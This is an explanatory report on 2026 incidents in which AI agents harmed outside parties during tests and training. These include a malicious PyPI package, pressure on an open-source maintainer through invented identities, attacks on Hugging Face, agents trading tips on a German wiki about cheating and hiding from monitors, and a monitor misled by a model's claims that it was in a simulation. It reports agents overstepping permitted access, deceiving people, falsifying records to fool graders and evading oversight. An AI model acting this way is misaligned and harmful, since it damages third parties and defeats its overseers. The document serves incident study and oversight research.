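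The second incident involved Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The exercise included a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist, so the model published a malicious package under that name. It had spent most of the session trying to open an account, and at one stage looked for cryptocurrency to pay for what it needed. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The model obtained credentials from one of these systems and used them to get into that company's live database.

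The third model was an internal research prototype. It could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later found that the application belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, identified the target as real and stopped.

Anthropic first cited this as grounds for cautious optimism because the newest of the three models had behaved best. The company then replayed the transcript from intermediate points to see what else the model might have done. In most replays the model continued the attack, and Anthropic now says that its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

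### AISI's runs on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs involving seven models and two simulated networks. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs (8.2%), agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

The rate differed widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, or 21% of its 43, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other one, or 3% of its 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, however. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs may therefore have resulted from an earlier one.

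In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American, AISI wrote in its report that this was the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour on a real person without being told to.

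Unlike the agent that attacked Shambaugh in a blog post, this agent had a task-related reason to pressure a maintainer. But in both cases a volunteer had to deal with an agent that would not accept a refusal, and the safeguard that worked was the volunteer's judgement. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second firm, in addition to AISI, disclosed further cases on the same day.

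### The case for a configuration failure

Anthropic argued in July that people made mistakes in setting up these tests, and that the models did what they had been told to do. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model is told to attack something, and good exercises include realistic details, so those details are not clear evidence that a target is real. A model that has been told it has no internet access may reasonably conclude that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look.

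Every set-up had a fault. AISI reports that some of its prompts wrongly suggested to agents that no solution existed within the intended scope. OpenAI's test included 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of those 198 are impossible. Agents with solvable tasks had much less reason to look for help. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

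The strongest point on this side is that fixing the faults would have protected the victims. If Anthropic's exercises had been sealed off from the internet as intended, Opus 4.7 could not have attacked anyone real, whatever its character. Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, read both OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures this way. He called OpenAI's more a story about containment than about an attacker, and argued that long-established security practice still decides how such cases end. Testers can also repair these faults now, whereas nobody knows how to guarantee a model's good judgement.

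### The case for misaligned persistence

The other view is that the models were misaligned, meaning they acted in ways their developers did not intend and would not have accepted. People who hold this view can point to what the models wrote. Before publishing its package, Mythos 5 reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided it was probably in a simulation and went ahead.

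In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier view and adopted much of this one. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had seen during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement after only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system, but did so far less often when doing so would have interfered with its plan.

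Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model said yes up to 88% of the time soon after it committed to publishing the package, but nearly 0% of the time by the point it published, although the evidence had been growing stronger. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model took that back in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

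In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to one specified flaw. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined it because they thought it would help the group. About 7% of the transcripts also contain small tests in which agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Their written reasoning was about fooling the automatic grader, not people. However, one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description, which could have misled anyone at the company who read it.

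OpenAI also found signs that training had taught this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no option to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Probing of this kind became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. These findings directly support the earlier account of how training can favour persistence.

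Anthropic searched its own training and found no such rise, so its search provides no similar evidence for Mythos 5. No one outside OpenAI has confirmed OpenAI's finding. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misconduct can be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned remedies would work. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover those questions.

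### Testing the two explanations

Neither explanation fits every incident equally well.

| Incident | Fault in the set-up | What the model recognised | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Impossible tasks and failed isolation | That the attack was out of scope | Most agents on the message board joined |
| Opus 4.7 | Open internet, and a real company with the fictional one's name | That the company was real | Continued in all four runs |
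| Mythos 5 at Anthropic | Open internet | Briefly, that publishing might be a real attack | Decided it was in a simulation and published |
| Research prototype | Open internet | Eventually, that the target was real | Stopped, perhaps by luck |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Some prompts implied that no permitted solution existed | Unclear | Pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were breaking the rules of the exercise, so a false belief that the target was simulated cannot explain the attack. They did hold a false belief about the grader, which gave them a motive for the attack but did not justify it.

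The Opus 4.7 case is harder for both sides to explain. The model correctly identified the company as real, but wrongly treated any reachable company with the right name as a legitimate target. When Anthropic replayed the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the incident, though even without them a careful human tester would have asked before deleting a stranger's records.

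The evidence about Mythos 5 is less damning than it first looks. At one point in the replays, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter it. But "might be real" can mean a very small chance. Asked for a number at a nearby point in the transcript, the model put the probability at 5%, then lowered it to 1% or 2% under further questioning. In the earlier worked decision, even an agent that cared fully about outsiders used the flaw if it put the chance of real harm below 42%.

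Another test supports this reading. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the system was live and on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. These results fit a model that has some concern for outsiders but badly underestimates the chance that any are present. That is still a serious fault, because at a 5% chance of harm, the agent in the worked decision should hold back if the possible loss is more than about 17 times the value of the task, and malicious code in a public registry could easily cause a larger loss. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

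AISI's case remains the hardest to judge. Its technical paper, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. The invented identities and edited messages show that the agent expected a suspicious reader, but it would have had to deceive a simulated maintainer in the same way. The misconfigured prompts do not settle the question either, because in some runs the agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

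An open connection explains how a model could reach a stranger's computer, and the model's dispositions explain what it did there. Holding one fixed and varying the other can show how much each contributes. Anthropic did this by testing different models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. In the same faulty set-up, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The set-up alone can't explain that gap. AISI's results support the same conclusion, provided that Mythos 5 did not receive more than its share of the faulty prompts and that the other models were capable of similar attacks.

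OpenAI instead varied the set-up, testing how often a model compromises systems outside the scope of ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. Dispositions and circumstances both have large effects, so a developer who fixes only one leaves substantial risk in place. OpenAI attributes the attack to both, describing it as misaligned behaviour in an unusual situation, brought about by impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents.

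### What carries over to deployed products

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely unless someone tells the agent to hack something, which an ordinary customer does not do. Products also have safeguards that the tests lacked. Anthropic reports that the classifiers it supplies with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that a separate check on risky actions in its coding product would have blocked two. OpenAI says its equivalent check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it tested.

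These are the companies' own figures for their own products, and OpenAI calls its results preliminary. OpenAI also does not give the starting rate, so its hundredfold reduction is hard to interpret. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled the monitor as well. A developer who relies on a second model to check the first needs to give it evidence besides the first model's explanation.

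Safeguards against hacking may also do little to prevent the harm described in the previous section. A classifier for detecting cyberattacks would have had little reason to flag a request to cancel a gym booking, which the gym's software accepted as routine. AISI wrote on 4 August that it saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. ABC published its report on the gym six days later, and the Medicare break-in was not yet public. Those two cases did not resemble an attack on a software maintainer, but they involved agents that had not been given a hacking task.

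The best evidence of a link between the tests and everyday work comes from OpenAI's training runs in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. One agent, asked to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents it could not open, tried to break into an internal service to reach them. Another needed a file from a protein database and, when ordinary searches failed, used a stranger's exposed credential to look for it on Hugging Face. Neither task involved security. Both agents had work they could not finish by permitted means, as commonly happens when a user pastes in a dead link or forgets to share a folder.

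An agent in that position needs an acceptable way to give up. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not established whether a working way to abort would have prevented the break-in. Developers could easily test whether such an option helps by giving agents impossible tasks, letting half of the agents report failure without penalty, and comparing how often each group attempts unauthorised access.

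## Observation: what log reviews and outside searches found

A case report depends on someone noticing harm and deciding to talk about it, but a search of records can also find sessions that nobody complained about. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI searched the logs of their own agents, while volunteers and independent researchers searched the public web for traces that agents had left.

A developer's logs contain the requests its agents sent and often the reasoning they wrote beforehand, so the logs can reveal a break-in that the victim never noticed. But the developer decides who may search them and how much to publish. Outsiders can search without the developer's permission, but only through what agents left in public, so they would miss an agent that read a confidential file and changed nothing.

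### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

According to the company statement quoted by Constellation Research, Anthropic reviewed evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model got into an organisation's live systems without authorization, using basic means such as weak passwords. In one incident, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. The other two incidents involved one run each.

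Six runs in 141,006 is about 43 in a million. With so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 16 to 93 in a million. Even that is too narrow, because it treats the six runs as independent, and the four Opus runs had the same cause. Counting those four as one event gives about 21 in a million, with an interval from about 4 to 62.

The count also leaves out runs in which a model attacked an outsider and failed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Either it was outside the 141,006 runs, or the first search missed it and the published rate was too low.

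### OpenAI's 50 petabytes

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began a much larger search of its training and evaluation records. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the records total about 50 petabytes, which OpenAI estimates would take one person 66 million years to read as plain text. The company is working back through them month by month on about 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day.

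OpenAI starts with a broad search, uses AI models to narrow the results in three passes, and has human investigators review each remaining case. Every step can miss real cases. If each of the four automated steps kept 90% of them, and the steps erred independently, only about 66% would reach a human. OpenAI could measure the loss by hiding known cases in the logs and counting how many reached the investigators. The AI reviewers need particular scrutiny because a model that reads another model's explanation may accept it as true, as happened with the monitor that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 incident.

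By 26 September 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) and other news reports give the same figure, but they all rely on OpenAI's own statement. The company sends a notice when a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorization or affected the availability of its systems, and says that it leans towards sending one when it is unsure. Zahn lists the five kinds of activity OpenAI has found so far:

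- Bypassing access controls.
- Using exposed credentials.
- Query or command injection, which includes SQL injection.
- Reaching the internals of running software, which ordinary users are not meant to see.
- "Agent spam", OpenAI's term for agents posting on other people's websites.

An organisation on the list could therefore have had anything from a few unwanted posts to a serious break-in. OpenAI says a notice does not mean that an agent saw private information or compromised a system. It considers the Hugging Face case the most severe it has found, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). The same report quotes OpenAI as admitting that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". Under the classification in the first section, some of these cases would be operator-side failures, with OpenAI as the operator.

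The review has also clarified part of the Australian case. OpenAI says its models accessed the websites of four government bodies in unauthorised ways: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal. Prime Minister Albanese counted four attempts and one success. His count is consistent with OpenAI's statement if the company's wording also covers cases like the health institute's, where the agents only bypassed controls against automated visitors. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, about eight weeks after the Medicare break-in.

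Later findings included other kinds of harm. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a Turkish newspaper report, says that agents copied 53 images to outside hosting sites, where anyone with the direct link could open them. ChatGPT users had uploaded the images, and OpenAI had included them in its training data. These users were third parties because OpenAI was running the agents. The company had removed the information linking the images to accounts, so it could not notify the people affected. OpenAI also confirmed unauthorized access to websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Commerce.

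By mid-November, the state of California had sued OpenAI. The lawsuit cites at least 80 incidents, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The state alleges that most of the break-ins OpenAI told organisations about had not been public and that some exposed employees' personal data. The state's figure does not contradict OpenAI's, because the state counts incidents and OpenAI counts organisations, and one incident can affect several organisations.

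Neither figure can be turned into a rate. The number of organisations notified does not show how many agents took part in each case; the attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved about 700. Fifty petabytes of data cannot be converted into a number of runs, because one long run may produce as much text as thousands of short ones.

### The German wiki

The best-known outside search began with DseWiki, a rarely edited German-language wiki for programmers that was open to edits from anyone. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, of the Nightingale Collective, published their findings on 4 September 2026. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the agents were working on some kind of web research test and helped one another with it by writing on pages they were only meant to read.

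Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents used DseWiki for roughly two months and exchanged advice on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. None of them needed to break into the site. Their task, finding answers to hard questions, was also closer to an ordinary errand than the hacking exercises were.

Reports differ on how much the agents wrote. Nolan gives more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts. The figures don't conflict, because 17,000 is more than 15,000, but they may also count different things. A wiki stores a new revision every time someone saves a page, so an agent that posts a message and later corrects it creates two revisions, while three replies saved together create only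 one. Deletions by moderators can add revisions that no agent made. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, so the total depends on what they counted in it.

The difference hardly affects the conclusion. DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fifteen thousand in two months is about 250 a day, and human visitors are very unlikely to have made that many.

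### Thirty sites, or ten, or twenty-three

Within hours of the report, other people were looking for more traces of the agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany and member of the volunteer group Swarmchasers, gave the Nightingale data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases the other agents had used. Satter and Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, reviewed the work of six sets of investigators, who disagreed on the number of sites but all put it above ten. The Nightingale researchers give a different figure in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

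| Searcher | Sites found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Russell DeGraff, software developer | At least 10 | Satter and Seetharaman |
| Swarmchasers | At least 14 | Axios |
| Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI | 18 | Satter and Seetharaman |
| Nightingale Collective | 10 | Axios |
| Nightingale Collective | At least 12 | Nolan |
| Nightingale Collective | 23 | Satter and Seetharaman |

The three Nightingale figures date from the days after the first report, when the group was still searching, and they may reflect different standards of proof. Von Arx described the 23 as credible finds, while the 10 were the ones the group had added to its published report. Adding up the searchers' totals would count many sites more than once, because most investigators found the same core of wikis, text-storage sites and two university link shorteners.

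Later searches brought the list to 30 sites and 7,203 edits. That is fewer than the agents made on DseWiki alone, so the total must either exclude DseWiki or use a narrower definition of an edit. Without further explanation, it cannot be treated as a correction of the earlier figure of 15,000, and anyone quoting both figures should say which sites each covers.

Von Arx told Reuters that nobody knew how much more there was. Her group and the others could roughly estimate the total from the overlap between their lists, as biologists do when they count animals. Suppose that Yoon's 18 sites and the Nightingale researchers' 23 had 12 in common. The Nightingale list would then contain two-thirds of Yoon's sites, and if it also contained two-thirds of all the sites, there would be about 35. If only six were in common, the estimate would be 69. The method assumes that the two searches were independent,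 but both could start from the text found on DseWiki. Searchers who look for the same phrases will find and miss the same sites, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Axios adds that most of the finds were only a handful of posts and that nobody had independently confirmed many of them, so the list of 30 sites does not show 30 cases comparable to DseWiki.

### How researchers traced the agents to OpenAI

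The attribution of the DseWiki activity to OpenAI is firm because the company has acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident". Before that, the researchers had only circumstantial evidence. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, but this was weak evidence by itself because anyone can choose such a name. Nolan reports that the activity also stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from people or entities linked to known OpenAI addresses, which is harder to explain if the agents belonged to another company.

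To attribute activity on the other sites, investigators compared it with activity on DseWiki. They looked for identical text posted at around the same time, the same usernames, or work on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. A good match links a site to the agents on DseWiki, and OpenAI's acknowledgement links those agents to the company.

A matching long random string is much better evidence than a matching question. The string is very unlikely to appear on two unrelated sites by chance, but agents from two companies could easily be working on the same question if both companies used the same test. Satter and Seetharaman report that some activity came from addresses on Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do a great many others. Edits that the sites dated between May and July are unlikely to be imitations, because the phrases did not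 become well known until September.

According to Axios, volunteers could read what the agents had posted on most of the new sites but had not traced the posts to any company, and OpenAI had acknowledged only DseWiki. The University of Toronto, whose link shortener was on the investigators' lists, later said that OpenAI had contacted it about possible activity there, which tentatively supports attributing the activity on that site to OpenAI. For the other sites, the evidence that agents were present is generally stronger than the evidence of who ran them.

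### The cost to a small site's owner

Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis, told Reuters that cleaning up DseWiki after the agents took hours. Checking and removing 15,000 edits one by one, at ten seconds each, would have taken more than 40 hours, so deleting whole pages presumably saved a lot of time. The agents tried to carry on after the moderators began deleting pages in June.

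A few hours of work would be a much larger burden for someone who maintains a nearly abandoned wiki without staff than for a company with a security team. The operator gained nothing from the agents' research and had no way to send a bill, which fits the definition of an externality given earlier. OpenAI contacted Leitner only after Reuters had shown the company its findings. He said the unsigned email he received fell well short of what he expected.

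Other owners had less to clean up or may not have noticed. Agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up for a high school class in 2008. They requested a single campus news address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. According to Nolan, they also collected access keys that people had accidentally left in public and used them to obtain crime figures from an FBI service. The figures were public and the agents did not enter a private database, so the FBI lost little. The keys' owners were more exposed, because the FBI's records would attribute the agents' requests to those owners. The agents also left one user's key in a log that anyone could read.

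Leitner warned against blaming the AI and said the people and organisations behind it were responsible. That view fits this case because the same company built the agents, chose their questions and set their restrictions.

### Four in 100,000 against 8 in 100

AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or 8.2%. That is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of 43 in a million. Nine of those ten runs involved Anthropic's own Mythos 5, so the difference doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are better behaved.

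The rate that a search reports depends on how often agents get an opportunity to harm an outsider, how often they take it, and what share of cases the search detects. The first two factors are the same as in the simulated mailbox experiment described earlier. Suppose one run in 1,000 gives the agent an opportunity, the agent takes it 8% of the time, and the search detects half the cases. The reported rate is then 0.001 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.00004, or 4 in 100,000. For an agent with the same tendency, the reported rate would be 8% if every run offered an opportunity and the search detected every case.

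These numbers are invented apart from the 8%, but real ones can show which factor matters most. If Anthropic's models had behaved as badly as AISI's in all 141,006 runs, there would have been about 11,600 cases, and a search that found six would have missed more than 99.9% of them. It is hard to believe that a company looking for exactly this behavior would miss so many. But if only about 73 runs had put the model in a position like the one AISI created, six cases would match AISI's rate. Missed cases probably explain some of the gap, but nearly all of it could be because few runs gave the model an opportunity to misbehave.

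Anthropic could check this without finding new incidents by having people read 1,000 runs chosen at random and count how many offered an opportunity. If ten did, about 1,400 of all the runs would have offered one, and six cases would mean that models took the opportunity roughly 0.4% of the time. That rate would be much more useful to compare with experiments. The comparison would still be imperfect because AISI counted unauthorised actions of any kind against outsiders, Anthropic counted successful break-ins, and the mix of models differed.

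The gap is even wider between log reviews and the experiments in which researchers planted flaws. Truffle Security designed its experiment so that every run gave the agent an opportunity to exploit one. There is good reason for this design, because at the rate Anthropic observed, researchers would need more than 23,000 runs to expect a single case. But the results only show what an agent does once it meets a particular obstacle. They don't measure how often it will meet one.

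For the same reason, 43 in a million is not a reliable estimate for customers' errands. Anthropic's runs were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, which makes break-ins more likely than in a product. But customers' agents routinely have an open connection and a real account, and they deal with broken links and forms that reject valid answers. The rate for errands could be higher or lower, and the log review does not show which.

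### What nobody has counted

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a comparable review of its customers' agents. The two existing reviews covered agents the companies ran themselves for training or evaluation, and Zahn notes that the agents behind OpenAI's notices did not come from ChatGPT. The gym agent would not appear in either review. People searching the public web would also have missed it, because it changed records in a private database and posted nothing.

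Customers' agents would be harder to review. The developer may have the text in which an agent planned a cancellation, but the result is in the gym's booking system. Reading customers' sessions also raises confidentiality questions that reading a company's own test logs mostly does not. A developer could start with customers who agree to take part and ask the services involved to confirm what changed, though these volunteers may be more careful than the average customer.

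Most of the counts also leave out failed and unnoticed attempts. A count of organisations notified can include only those the developer has identified, and OpenAI expects to find more cases. Outside searches find the sites where agents left the most text, which may not be where they did the most damage.

Developers also decide what to count. A definition based on break-ins, like Anthropic's, would leave out DseWiki, where the agents edited pages that were open to everyone. OpenAI's definition includes it as spam. If each affected computer counted as a case, the Mythos 5 package would be 15 cases instead of one. Each choice is defensible, but if companies choose separately, their totals won't be comparable.

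A developer that finds an incident must still decide whether to publish it. Nolan writes that unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known about the wiki for weeks before the outside researchers published their report, and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. OpenAI has since issued disclosure principles, but the public learned of DseWiki from people who had no access to the company's logs. It is therefore difficult to treat a developer's silence about other sites as evidence that nothing happened there.

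Independent access to the logs would help with this if the investigators can choose where to look. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that outside groups depend on the company's goodwill for access and so have a reason not to press too hard. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that will give Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. An agreement that left out May and June 2026, for instance, would exclude the Medicare break-in and much of the known activity on the wikis.

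## Agents with different operators at one service

One company could have stopped the agents on DseWiki because they all came from one developer, but the agents that visit a gym's booking page may belong to hundreds of customers who don't know one another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that an AI system can work as intended on its own and still contribute to serious harm across its network. One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One user doing this is a nuisance, but if 200 gym members each had an agent book places in five classes and then went to only one, they would fill 50 classes of 20 people and leave an average of 16 places empty in each.

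Hammond and colleagues sort such failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate. In one experiment, two models, one trained on American driving conventions and the other on Indian ones, failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. Agents with different goals can come into conflict, which they define broadly as any outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. Agents that ought to compete, such as those setting prices for rival shops, can collude.

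Agents racing for class places are in conflict, because they are all trying to get the same thing and most of them can't. Making each agent more faithful to its operator could make it compete harder.

### Two hundred agents and twenty places

Suppose 200 members each send an agent to get one of 20 places in a popular class, and each agent checks the booking page every 10 seconds. The service receives 20 requests a second, or 72,000 an hour, but each operator is responsible for only 360 of those. If the same 200 people each checked by hand four times an hour, they would send a total of 800 requests an hour.

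Suppose this service can answer only 15 requests a second, though many could handle 20. If the agents keep to their schedule, the queue grows by five requests a second. After a minute, a member who wants to read the timetable has to wait behind 300 other requests, which takes about 20 seconds. An operator who paused one agent would reduce the load from 20 requests a second to 19.9. Fifty operators would each have to pause one to stop the queue growing, and none of them knows about the others.

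The agents also have a reason to check more often. Twenty checks arrive every second, so if all 20 places open at once, they are gone in about a second. An agent that checks every 10 seconds has a 10% chance of checking during that second. If one agent switches to checking every five seconds, its chance rises to 20%. If all 200 operators' agents switch, each agent's chance falls back to 10%, the places are gone in half a second, and the load doubles to 144,000 requests an hour. A person who needs three seconds to load the page and click has no chance in either case.

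The service's owner could end this race by collecting requests until a deadline and drawing 20 names. Each agent would still have a 10% chance, but the service would receive 200 requests in total, and people booking by hand would have the same chance as the agents.

### When several agents can cancel bookings

Suppose the service lets any customer cancel another customer's booking, as the Australian gym's software did, and ten of the 200 agents discover this. On average, one of the ten already has a place. If each of the other nine cancels a booking whenever it checks and finds the class full, together they cancel 54 bookings a minute, and the average booking lasts about 22 seconds.

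The ten agents gain almost nothing. A cancelled place goes to whichever agent checks next, and agents without a place make about 18 checks a second. If an agent took half a second to book after cancelling, about nine others would check before it. When booking closes, each of the 200 agents still has roughly a 10% chance of holding a place.

Members who booked by hand days earlier are the most clearly harmed. They have no agent to rebook them, and at this rate they will almost certainly lose their places within a few minutes. The 190 agents that never cancelled anything also keep losing bookings, and the gym has to deal with people who arrive for a class they thought they had booked.

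Exploitation of the flaw could spread without any agent telling another about it. An agent that finds its booking gone may look for the cause, discover that cancellation is unprotected, and exploit this in return. From the service's side, this retaliation would look the same as the original misuse.

Each operator sees only that its agent got a place, lost it and tried again, which could also happen if other customers had changed their plans. Chocron and colleagues describe evidence as split between a model's host and the injured party. Here it could also be spread over several hosts. The service receives every request, but each comes from a valid member's account. It could detect the problem by comparing the account that cancelled a booking with the account that made it, if its logs include both.

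These figures assume that the agents act independently. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, which would give them the same weaknesses. If each agent has a separate 5% chance of finding the flaw, about ten of the 200 will find it. If all 200 run on one model and behave identically, the same 5% could mean that they all find it one time in twenty and otherwise none do. With 180 agents cancelling, the average booking would last about one second. Shared habits can also cause congestion. If agents all check on the exact minute, their requests arrive in a burst, even though the hourly total is unchanged.

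### Experiments on shared resources

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a simple model in which five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. If their requests add up to more than 20, each agent receives its request multiplied by (20 ÷ total)². If all five ask for 4 units, they each get 4. If all five ask for 8, the total is 40 and they each get 8 × (20/40)² = 2, so half the server's capacity goes unused.

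If one agent asks for 8 units while the other four ask for 4 each, the total is 24. The first agent gets about 5.6 units and the others get 2.8 each. Every agent therefore has a reason to ask for more than its share, although all of them do worse when they all do so. The rule also leaves less for the agents that asked for a fair amount, much as overload at the gym slows the page for people who checked it once.

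Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had language-model agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a limited resource. The agents often did worse than if they had flipped coins, and more capable agents made overload more frequent. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found, however, that sophistication helps or hurts depending on the ratio of capacity to agents. When there was plenty for everyone, overload almost disappeared. That experiment used seven very small, old models, the largest with 410 million parameters, so its results may not apply to current agents. The gym's 20 places for 200 agents would count as scarcity by any measure.

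Agents can also respond to another agent's overuse of a shared resource by taking more themselves. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a test in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage shared resources such as fish in a lake. Even the best models prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues connect this result with earlier work in which one agent's overuse often led others to take more. The models tested in GovSim date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

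There is some evidence that agents can cooperate with each other. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents tended to cooperate when their goals covered several rounds and their instructions presented the situation as one where everyone could gain. They often cited fairness in their written reasoning. An errand such as "get me into Tuesday's class" meets neither condition, because it lasts only one round and customers are competing for limited places.

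Cooperation between agents can also harm outsiders. One of the games in that paper was Cournot competition, in which rival firms each decide how much to produce. If the firms' agents cooperate by producing less, customers pay a higher price.

### Agents of Chaos

The experiments above limit an agent's choices to a number or a yes-or-no answer. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents much more freedom. In February 2026, they set up six agents on OpenClaw, each with its own virtual machine, storage that lasted between sessions, and the ability to run any command. The agents had email accounts and used Discord, a group chat service, to talk to their owners (the study's term for operators), other people and one another. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

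The paper presents eleven main cases and five more in which the researchers' attempts failed.

| Case | What happened | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A secret | Ash wiped its own email set-up to protect a stranger's secret | A researcher pressed for deletion and approved the reset |
| 2. Strangers' requests | Agents ran commands and handed over email records | Researchers asked, sometimes claiming urgency |
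| 3. Private data | Jarvis revealed a social security number and bank details | A researcher asked for whole emails |
| 4. Looping | Ash and Flux messaged each other for about an hour | A researcher told each to answer the other |
| 5. Denial of service | An email server stopped working | A researcher sent large attachments |
| 6. Provider's limits | Quinn's answers on sensitive political topics broke off | Ordinary questions, without any trick |
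| 7. Guilt | Ash deleted memories and agreed to leave the server | A researcher rejected each apology as too little |
| 8. False identity | Ash wiped its files and accepted a new administrator | A researcher used the owner's name |
| 9. Shared skills | Doug taught Mira to download papers, harmlessly | A researcher asked Doug to share what it had learned |
| 10. Planted rules | Ash removed people from a chat server and tried to shut down other agents | A researcher planted the rules and told Ash to follow them |
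| 11. Libel | Ash emailed its contacts a false accusation | A researcher posed as the owner |

In nine of the eleven cases, a person provoked the failure or pushed the agent towards it. Cases 6 and 9 involved no provocation, but case 9 caused no harm, and the failure in case 6 came from limits that the model's provider had imposed.

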